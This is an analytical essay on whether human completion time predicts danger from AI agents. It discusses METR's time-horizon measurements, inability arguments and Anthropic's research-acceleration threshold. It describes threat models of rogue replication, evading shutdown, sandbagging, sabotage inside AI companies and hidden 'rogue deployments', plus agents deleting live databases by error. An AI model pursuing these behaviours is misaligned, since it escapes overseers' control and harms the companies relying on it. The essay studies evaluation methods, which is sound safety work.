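# Does human completion time predict which tasks are dangerous for autonomous AI agents?

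## Agents, human completion time and what counts as dangerous

Human completion time is how long a skilled person takes to finish a task. Organisations that test AI agents use it to measure difficulty. They time people on a set of tasks, run an agent on the same set, and report how long a task the agent can handle. Completion time is also used in arguments about safety, since a model that can manage only an hour of skilled work seems unable to carry out a crime that would take an expert months. But it may be a poor guide to which tasks are dangerous, even if it predicts well which ones are hard for an agent.

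An engineer logged in to a company's server can delete the live customer database with one command that takes about ten seconds to type. If the company keeps no backup, the records are gone and the business may fail. Another engineer spends forty hours cleaning up a century of rainfall records as a training exercise, using a copy of a public archive on a computer with no network connection. The job is hard because station names change, inches turn into millimetres halfway through, and each correction exposes another inconsistency further back. Its human completion time is 14,400 times that of the deletion, yet the worst possible result is a spoiled copy that nobody was going to use.

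Difficulty concerns what an agent is able to do. Danger concerns how much harm follows when it acts, and how likely that harm is.

### Agents and task suites

An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The model itself only produces text. A program called a scaffold passes that text to the tools, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or text. If a chatbot suggests a command that deletes files on a server, a person still has to run it, but an agent with access to the server can run it itself.

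Evaluators compare agents and people on a set of tasks called a task suite. The best-known suite for this purpose comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together its 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and thirty hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with a fixed rating of eight hours each. The remaining 66 are single steps that take a software developer one to thirty seconds.

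In one three-second task, the agent picks out the shell script from four file names. In a nine-minute task, it must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In one eight-hour task, it must make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors, while keeping all the tool's functions. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

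In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein explained that software dominates the list partly because the threat models METR worries about most involve software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. (A threat model describes how an AI system's abilities could lead to serious harm.) Rein also gave a more practical reason, that a computer can check whether code works far more easily than whether a short story is good.

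A long task in METR's sense is one like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements, describes a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. The rainfall job, unlike forty hours of retyping numbers, is long in this sense because its corrections depend on one another.

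### How evaluators time people

A baseline is a timed human attempt at a task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. They had no baselines for 21 tasks, so they estimated the completion times themselves.

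People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the one-step tasks, but in only 286 of 558 at the longer tasks. METR averages the times of the successful attempts only. Rein would have liked to use the failures too, since an expert's failure is evidence that a task is hard, but thought that doing it properly would take many more attempts per task. METR adds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), found that counting the failed attempts raises the measured horizons by 28 to 47%.

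The average is a geometric mean, which for n people is the nth root of their times multiplied together. If three engineers finish a task in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is about 3.7 hours. One very slow person raises the geometric mean much less than the ordinary average. Rein favors the geometric mean because completion times vary by multiples, with some people taking several times as long as others. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

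These people have also never seen the code before, have no colleague to ask, and know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving contractors some real issues from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. This makes completion time hard to interpret when judging danger, because sabotage that takes a freelancer two hours might take an insider ten minutes. An agent that has spent weeks working inside a company's systems may be closer to the insider.

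METR deliberately chose a measure, human completion time, that doesn't account for how rare a skill is. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that people who can solve a certain kind of differential equation take about as long to do it as most people take to multiply 67 by 34 on paper, though the equation is clearly harder in some sense. Rein agreed that the measure misses this. Models were already doing well on benchmarks that tested rare knowledge while still struggling with everyday chores, so METR wanted something closer to the number of actions a task requires. A procedure that only a dozen people in the world could carry out is therefore a one-hour task if it takes them an hour. Where a shortage of experts has prevented a harm, human completion time will understate the danger.

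### The time horizon

With a time for every task, evaluators can ask how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, turned every result into a pass or a fail, and fitted this curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent completes the task, t is the human completion time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit estimates h and β for each agent. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the bracket is zero and p is one half, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. With natural logarithms, the curve can also be written in terms of odds as p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

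Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so a ratio of five between the horizons implies a β of about 0.86 (log 4 / log 5). An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a little below METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), would almost always succeed at the ten-second deletion, where h/t is 720 and the odds are about 287 to 1 (99.7%). On the forty-hour rainfall job, h/t is one twentieth and its chance of success would be 7%.

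If the horizon grows twentyfold, to forty hours, the chance of finishing the rainfall job rises from 7% to 50%, and the chance of carrying out the deletion rises from 99.7% to 99.97%. Those decimals are unreliable, since Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute that a single smooth curve does not capture. Still, almost all of the improvement is on the harmless job, because the agent could already do the destructive one at the shorter horizon.

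The horizon is the amount of sequential human work that an agent can replace with a 50% chance of success. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can run by itself. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up, so an agent might finish in a few hours a task that takes a person eight.

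The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that can differ a great deal in difficulty, even when they take people the same time. METR found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is also measured on software and similar work. METR estimates that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

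The newest measurements are in METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though the human times are mostly estimates. In May, METR had warned about its earlier suite: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

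Long tasks are scarce, and evaluators have more often guessed their human times than measured them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis make such estimates less certain still. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely changes with human time among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes.

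### Harm from success and harm from failure

An agent can do damage by getting its task right or by getting it wrong.

Harm from success is harm that happens because the agent completes its task. For example, a criminal asks for a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and the agent builds one that works. The same category covers goals the agent sets itself. If it copies itself to a rented server against its developer's wishes, the harm still depends on the copying having worked. An agent can't cause this kind of harm when the task is too hard for it to complete.

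Harm from failure results from an error or side effect during an acceptable task. For example, an agent asked to clean up a test system might mistake the live database for the test one and delete customer records, as has happened to real companies. The difficulty of a task doesn't prevent this kind of harm, and a less competent agent may well be more dangerous.

The deletion command can cause harm when an agent succeeds at what a saboteur ordered, or when a confused agent fails at a maintenance task by running it. It takes ten seconds in both cases, so completion time cannot distinguish them.

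A time horizon is based on completed tasks, so it is fairly direct evidence about harm from success. It provides almost no evidence about harm from failure, because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that gives up and to one that wipes the disk. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model, and sorted them by cause. In 16 of them the agent had abandoned the task too early, which usually does no damage. The other categories, such as poor planning and mistakes in reasoning, describe the agent's error but not the damage it would have done outside a test environment. Similarly, the 99.7% figure for the deletion is the chance that the agent succeeds when it tries, and the curve does not show how often it would run the command by accident.

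The 50% success threshold is not especially well suited to judging either misuse or accidents. A criminal may be content with one success in ten if trying again is easy, and for the agent with a two-hour horizon, the curve falls to 10% success at tasks of about 26 hours. (Repeated attempts help less than independent ones would, because GPT-5 failed many tasks every time.) A company worried about accidents needs something like 99% reliability, which the same agent's curve reaches only at tasks of 34 seconds. The 34-second figure is calculated from the curve, not measured. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty tasks among them. A two-hour horizon at 50% is therefore weak evidence about what a determined misuser can get out of an agent or whether the agent is safe to leave alone with a database.

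### Features that make a task dangerous

Three properties of a task bear on how much harm follows from it, whichever way the harm comes about.

Irreversibility is the degree to which people cannot undo an action's effects in time and with acceptable effort and expense. Deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential letter to a journalist is highly irreversible, while deleting a file that has a backup is much less so.

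Resource acquisition means gaining money, computing power, credentials or access that the agent did not start with. An agent acquires a resource if it comes across an administrator's password in a configuration file and logs in with it, even if it does so only to finish its task.

Detectability describes how likely someone who can correct an error is to notice it, how soon they would notice, and how much effort or money that would take. A website outage is easy to detect, but a wrong decimal point in a table of drug doses may go unnoticed until a patient falls ill.

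None of these definitions includes time spent on the task. The deletion is highly irreversible and easy to detect, and it requires no new resources once the engineer is logged in. The rainfall job scores low on irreversibility and resource acquisition. It may well score worse than the deletion on detectability, since a wrong correction deep in the records is easy to miss, but a missed error here does no harm.

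### What it would mean for hours to predict danger

The claim that human completion time predicts danger could mean at least three things, and different evidence would settle each.

The claim could mean that longer tasks tend to be more dangerous than shorter ones. A single pair such as the deletion and the rainfall job cannot refute this, because a tendency allows exceptions. To test it, someone would rate a large, varied set of tasks for danger without looking at the completion times, then check whether longer tasks generally received higher ratings. The result would depend on which tasks were included. A suite of self-contained exercises on isolated machines might show no relation because no task in it is dangerous.

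The claim could be about a floor, meaning that serious harm requires tasks that take humans at least some minimum number of hours. This is the version that supports an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot complete the tasks that a threat model requires. A floor can exist even if completion time fails to rank tasks by danger. Perhaps every route to a catastrophe takes an expert hundreds of hours, while most jobs of that length, like the rainfall records, are harmless. A tendency can have exceptions, but a single short route to serious harm would disprove the floor.

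The deletion looks like such an exception, but a defender of the floor could give two replies. The first is that losing a database, however bad for the company, is not the kind of catastrophe that inability arguments are about. The second is that the deletion takes ten seconds only for somebody who is already logged in. An outsider would have to break in first, and the whole attack might take weeks. Both replies are reasonable for harm from success. They are much weaker for harm from failure, because the owner has given the agent its login as part of the job and the task really is only ten seconds long. The height of any floor therefore depends on what access the agent already has, and a floor measured in a sealed test environment need not hold for the same agent at work. The curve also makes the floor less sharp, since an agent with a two-hour horizon still has some chance of completing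 a twenty-hour task.

Or the claim could be that human completion time improves an evaluator's estimate of a task's danger even when the evaluator already knows whether the task's effects are reversible, what access it involves and how soon somebody would notice a mistake. If D is danger, t is human time and X is everything else the evaluator knows, the question is whether the average of D given X and t differs from the average of D given X alone. The natural comparison is between tasks that match on X and differ in length, such as ten minutes and ten hours of work on the same live database with the same permissions and backups.

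Human completion time can predict danger without adding to what other facts about a task already show, and it can add information even when longer tasks are not more dangerous overall. Children with bigger feet read better because both feet and reading improve with age, so shoe size doesn't help a teacher predict reading ability once she knows a child's age. The same may be true of completion time. If managers grant wider permissions for bigger projects, long tasks will be more dangerous on average, but all of the danger will come from the permissions. Alternatively, companies might keep their longest projects on well-guarded test systems. Long tasks would then look safer overall, even though, among tasks with equal safeguards, each extra hour still gives the agent more chances to do damage.

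## Why evaluators used human hours as a measure of danger

The claim about a floor, that serious harm requires tasks above some minimum length, has mattered most in practice, because evaluators relied on it when they judged whether particular models were safe to develop. Written out in full, the inability argument goes like this:

1. An agent can cause a catastrophe by itself only if it completes long chains of skilled work.
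2. Agents succeed less often as human completion time grows.
3. The agent being tested has a short time horizon.
4. So that agent cannot cause a catastrophe by itself.

The premise about long chains applies to every route to catastrophe, including routes nobody has thought of yet. It also assumes that the work can't be split into short, independent pieces, because an agent with a one-hour horizon could run a thousand copies of itself on a job made up of one-hour pieces. Outside help shortens the chain too. For example, a criminal who has already bought a stolen password saves the agent the days it might have spent getting one. The premise only concerns harm that an agent causes by succeeding at its task.

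For human hours to measure danger, agents' success rates must fall as tasks get longer in the kind of work the threat model involves, although evaluators mostly test this on software exercises. The rates must also fall steeply enough that an agent has almost no chance of completing tasks as long as those in the threat model. METR reasoned in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single step. If that is right, adding steps should make almost any kind of task harder for them.

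The measured horizon has to be close to the best the agent can do. An agent will look weaker than it is if the prompt or scaffold is poor, or if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The measurement also goes out of date as the developer keeps training the model and users build better tools around it.

### METR's 2024 protocol

METR quantified the inability argument in March 2024, in an example protocol for testing whether a model could pose risks by acting autonomously. The protocol covered AI systems that can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without a person being the bottleneck. A thief could steal a model and set it to work, so the system need not have escaped or have harmful goals of its own. METR excluded other dangers, such as a model whose advice helps a novice to engineer a pandemic, and recommended separate tests for those.

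METR wanted a single number for practical reasons. Companies needed a measure they could commit to in advance, and outsiders needed to be able to check the result without trusting a few insiders' judgment. A small team had to be able to run the tests in about a month for a few million dollars. METR also wanted the number to rise smoothly, so that a company could see how far it was from a threshold and forecast when it would reach it. Sorting tasks by human hours met these needs fairly well. It also let METR add tasks later without moving the thresholds, because each band of task length keeps the same weight however many tasks it contains.

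There are seven bands, or levels, each covering a fourfold range of human time. Level 0 covers one to four minutes and level 6 covers 64 to 256 hours. To score an agent, evaluators work out its average success rate at each level and add the seven rates together to get L. They then convert L into a horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

An agent that always succeeds at levels 0, 1 and 2 and always fails above them has an L of 3. Its horizon H is 4^3 = 64 minutes, where level 3 begins. For an agent with less consistent results, H is roughly the length at which its failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones.

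METR illustrated the score with four imaginary agents. Here are the success rates of agents 2 and 4, next to an example task from each level.

| Level | Human time | Example task | Profile 2 | Profile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Very quick research or coding task | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Small debugging problem | 97% | 70% |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Fix a problem with a Linux server | 95% | 60% |
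| 3 | 1–4 hours | Make a phishing site with a plausible domain, login page and email | 85% | 50% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find possible duplicate payments, using historical exchange rates and handling every time-zone problem | 0% | 30% |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Find a weakness in a network, write a worm to exploit it and turn the network into a botnet | 0% | 20% |
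| L | | | 4.47 | 3.70 |
| H | | | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

Profile 2 finishes most day-long tasks and nothing longer. Profile 4 fails 30% of tasks that take a person around ten minutes but finishes 20% of month-long ones. The formula gives Profile 2 a horizon almost three times as long as Profile 4's, even though only Profile 4 ever completes a task at the level of the botnet. With five independent attempts at such a task, Profile 4 would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

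The profiles rank this way because a percentage point of success counts the same at every level. Compared with Profile 2, Profile 4 gains 50 points on the two longest levels and loses 127 points on the four levels between four minutes and sixteen hours. Twenty extra points multiply the horizon by 4^0.2, or about 1.3, whether they come from botnet tasks or small debugging problems.

A defender of the score could reply that real agents don't look like Profile 4, whose success rate only falls from 50% to 20% as tasks grow from about 2 hours to 128. Kwa and colleagues' later measurements imply a β of about 0.86, and an agent with that slope and a two-hour horizon would finish only about 3% of 128-hour tasks. If success falls at a similar rate for every agent, the agent with the higher score will also be more likely to build the botnet. This is a good reply, but the ranking then depends on that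 similarity between agents, which METR hadn't yet tested in 2024.

The order of the levels is also unrelated to harm. METR placed making a phishing site, which thieves use to steal passwords, at level 3. Searching for duplicate payments, an ordinary bookkeeping task, is two levels higher because exchange rates and time zones complicate it. An agent that learned to do the bookkeeping but still couldn't make a convincing phishing site would move up the scale without becoming more useful to a thief.

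METR acknowledged in the protocol that the hours a task takes a human are "not a great metric of task difficulty for models, or of risk-relevant capabilities". It also noted that the score ignored how relevant each task was to risk, and that nobody had checked whether the score matched researchers' best guesses about which models were dangerous. METR hoped to eventually replace the score with separate scores for different abilities, such as social engineering and software development.

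If a model scored below one hour, METR still thought it unlikely that keeping the model, using it inside the company, releasing it, or building a successor with up to four times the effective compute would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The 0.1% matches an example elsewhere in the protocol, in which a company that accepts a 1% risk over its whole lifetime might allow 0.1% for its next few increases in scale.

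Hours alone can't produce a figure that low. On a curve with a β of 0.86, an agent with a one-hour horizon has about a 1.5% chance of finishing a 128-hour task, and its chance only drops to 0.1% for tasks of around 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. (The curve may not hold for tasks that long, and METR's score isn't quite the same as the later 50% horizon.) Most of the reassurance must therefore come from other assumptions. Perhaps a catastrophe needs far more than one botnet, or people would notice the attack and stop it. METR listed the world's response to an attack among the things it was unsure about, and said it had no general mapping from scores to risk that it could defend.

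### The reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

By 2025 METR was applying the argument to real models. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late that year, METR named two threat models it saw as precursors to an AI takeover. One was AI R&D automation, in which AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise set off an explosive improvement in AI. The other was rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of people and evade shutdown. METR thought the risk of takeover was probably low overall if AI systems lacked the abilities needed for both.

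METR had reached the same conclusion about GPT-5 a few months earlier, when it measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. It based that conclusion on other checks as well as the horizon. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), another AI model read through GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. These checks support the premise that the horizon really is short, which the 2024 protocol had left testers to verify.

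GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did slightly better, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and an 80% horizon of about half an hour. To estimate how far OpenAI might get in the next six months, METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and allowed for OpenAI having had equally capable models in-house some time before release. The pessimistic end of the range, the 97.5th percentile, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most ways of calculating this would give an upper bound under 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was below what either threat model required.

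METR illustrated a 20-hour horizon by listing tasks it expected an agent with that horizon to fail at least half the time. They included rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it, writing a solver for a hard version of tic-tac-toe, and making a program that tells people when and where to go stargazing. These tasks are harmless, but they stand in for dangerous work because METR expected that work to be even harder.

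For rogue replication, METR argued that an agent would have to hide from police and fraud investigators, which takes much more reliability than passing a coding test. For AI R&D automation, it argued that checking and correcting code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. So even if an agent wrote all the code instantly, engineers who still had to check it would work less than ten times faster. A tenfold speed-up would need agents that people hardly have to supervise.

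The 20-hour figure was a rough guide, and an agent could still complete some longer tasks. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which implies a β of 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would then complete an 80-hour task one time in five. METR's conclusion therefore depended heavily on its observation that agents do worse in real life than on benchmarks. For example, agents that could solve hard hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

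That observation is reassuring about the harm an agent could do by succeeding, since a clumsy agent is unlikely to outwit a fraud team. But the same agent may be running a company's servers, where it could do harm by failing. METR's two threat models cover only harm from success. METR also left out sabotage inside AI companies because it found it hard to decide which kinds to include, though it acknowledged that agents might contribute to a takeover this way without first automating research or replicating. The inability argument is harder to make for sabotage, because an agent working inside the company already has much of the access it would need.

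The tests were also nearing the limit of what they could measure. METR estimated that limit with a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This composite agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed tasks that seemed faulty, so the tests might not have been able to measure an agent at the 20-hour level.

### What happened when horizons passed these limits

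An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, also included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. GPT-5's horizon was already in that range in August 2025. In early 2026, Cotra estimated that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, well above the range.

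Then models' time horizons passed 16 hours, the point above which METR calls its own measurements unreliable. The Decoder reported that the first model to do so was Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model. METR gave no precise estimates above 16 hours because only five of its 228 tasks were that long. Its projection of 13 hours 25 minutes covered only OpenAI's models, so a longer horizon at Anthropic doesn't refute it. But evaluators could no longer cite a horizon comfortably below 20 hours.

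A long horizon doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since most long jobs are harmless. Once an agent can do the work, evaluators can no longer cite inability as a reason to think it safe and have to find another.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), posted in May, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own evaluations and partly because nobody had publicly reported that kind of automation.

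By then METR was assessing whole companies as well as individual models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR found that when progress was easy to check, as in copying the behavior of an existing program, agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

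Any single figure in hours leaves out how an agent's ability varies between kinds of task. An agent might complete reprogramming that would take a person weeks but fail to hide from an investigator, even if hiding would take a person only an afternoon. If a threat model depends on hiding, the agent's skill at reprogramming is nearly irrelevant to it.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a serious effort to shut it down. This is still an argument about what the agents can't do, but it is based on whether people could detect and stop a rogue deployment, and it doesn't use human hours. METR expected the argument to weaken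 because more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, similarly allows a developer's first case that the risk of AI sabotage is low to rely heavily on what models cannot do. Specifically, the developer can argue that models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which Anthropic says would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. As risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add some combination of restrictions on what agents can reach, monitoring, and evidence about how models tend to behave.

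METR's newer work on individual models has also moved away from its own timed tasks. To judge how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests itself, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a budget.

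### The research-acceleration threshold

Anthropic's current threshold for the danger that AI might automate AI research doesn't include task length. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably have to do with automated research.

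Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Because progress compounds, if better methods and more computing power normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 9 × 9, or 81, times more effective. Making each researcher twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

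Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applied the updated threshold to models that existed by mid-July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic tested whether models could replace its researchers. It gave them problems that its staff had already solved in their own work, and counted how often a model found the underlying cause. The best result was 62.8%, from an unreleased internal model. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

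Whether AI had doubled the pace of research was a much closer call. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the AI consultant Markus Brinsa, compares Anthropic's public report with what METR revealed about the private version. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

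In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgments are consistent because Anthropic describes a doubling as a potential early warning of a much more extreme danger, in which AI-driven research multiplies the effective scale of AI training by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

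METR published a broader investigation on the same day. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the investigation, which took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

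*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment by Cotra, who works at METR. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Cotra read the investigation alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold. The range of estimates is too wide to settle this, since its lower end would mean almost no acceleration.

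This threshold is more closely tied to how harm would happen than a count of hours is. If the fear is that AI will improve faster than anyone can manage, it makes sense to measure how fast AI is improving. But the threshold was designed for a company's whole research program, so evaluators can't use it to judge whether it is safe to give an agent a particular task, such as cleaning up a live database.

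### The defence of hours as an early warning

METR can fairly say that it never presented hours as a measure of danger in their own right. It described the 2024 protocol as "intended only as a conservative early warning". If a model reached a worrying score, METR thought the right response would often be to pause and design better tests. Expensive protections could wait until those tests showed a real risk. A crude measure is good enough for this purpose if it errs toward warning too early, and it doesn't have to rank phishing and bookkeeping correctly by danger.

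The defence is strong for the models METR was evaluating at the time. Kwa and colleagues later measured the horizons of the best models of early 2024 at only a few minutes. An agent that usually failed at ordinary computer tasks that take a person an hour was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe autonomously by any route, and an evaluator could conclude this without a detailed theory of how catastrophes happen.

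But measuring danger in human hours errs on the side of caution for only some dangers. It gives no early warning of a ten-second mistake like the database deletion. METR could reply that its protocol was about catastrophes, but that reply is weaker for sabotage inside an AI company, because METR itself regards such sabotage as a possible path to a takeover.

An early warning is also only useful if better tests are ready when it comes. METR warned in 2024 that if companies rewrote their evaluations whenever a model crossed a threshold, they would be under intense pressure to write new ones that produced the results they wanted. It asked for independent experts and, where possible, the public to examine the replacements. Mowshowitz now expects any leading company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way around it. He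 did not object much to Anthropic's new wording on automated research, though he found it harder to follow than the old wording.

Independent experts examined the replacement in 2026, but the public mostly could not. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can reanalyze the factor of 1.97, as outsiders such as ErnestScribbler could with METR's time horizons.

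## How well human hours predict whether an agent succeeds

The inability argument depends on agents succeeding less often at tasks that take people longer, and METR's early data showed this pattern. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the best models completed almost every task that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of the tasks that took more than about four hours. Models can now complete much longer tasks, but on software tasks their success rate still falls as human completion time grows.

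*BRIDGE* (2026) presents a method for predicting human completion times from AI results. It estimates how difficult each task is for AI from how models perform on it, then compares that difficulty with the logarithm of human time. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

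METR's curve assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount, whether the task grows from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In October 2026 Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped this assumption and reanalyzed METR's public results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Their main model has two parts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

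As in METR's curve, p is the chance of success and t is the human completion time. The agent's ability is α, and the task's difficulty is θ. The function f converts human time into difficulty in the same way for every agent, and its curve can bend but never slope downward. The family effect allows related tasks to be hard or easy together, and the task effect covers any other reason one task is harder than another of the same length.

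The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so learning that a task takes 25 minutes instead of 3 barely changes an evaluator's estimate of whether an agent will fail. Fithian and Nguyen fitted both the bent line and a straight one on some families of tasks and tested them on others. The bent line predicted better on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes.

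They still judged human time a strong predictor of success on METR's software tasks. The human times they used have the same weaknesses as METR's, since for 29% of the tasks an expert supplied the time because METR had no usable baseline.

They also found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task have the same result more often than METR's curve implies. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of agent-task pairs would have had the same result every time, but the actual share was 83%. So when the curve predicts a 10% chance of success on tasks of a certain length, it usually means that the agent succeeds almost every time on roughly one in ten of those tasks and hardly ever on the rest.

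### What this does to a safety margin

Suppose an evaluator says that an attack would take an expert 20 hours and that the agent's horizon is 2 hours. How much protection this tenfold margin offers depends on where it falls on the curve. For an agent with a 3-minute horizon, a tenfold margin offers almost no protection, because 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder than tasks it already completes half the time. Between 30 minutes and 5 hours, a tenfold margin reflects a real gap in ability.

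METR's 2024 protocol treated scores below one hour as reassuring. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. The threshold was fifteen times that, but most of the protection came from the final doubling, from 30 minutes to an hour, because tasks got little harder for agents between 4 and 30 minutes. Nobody had noticed this flat stretch when the protocol was written.

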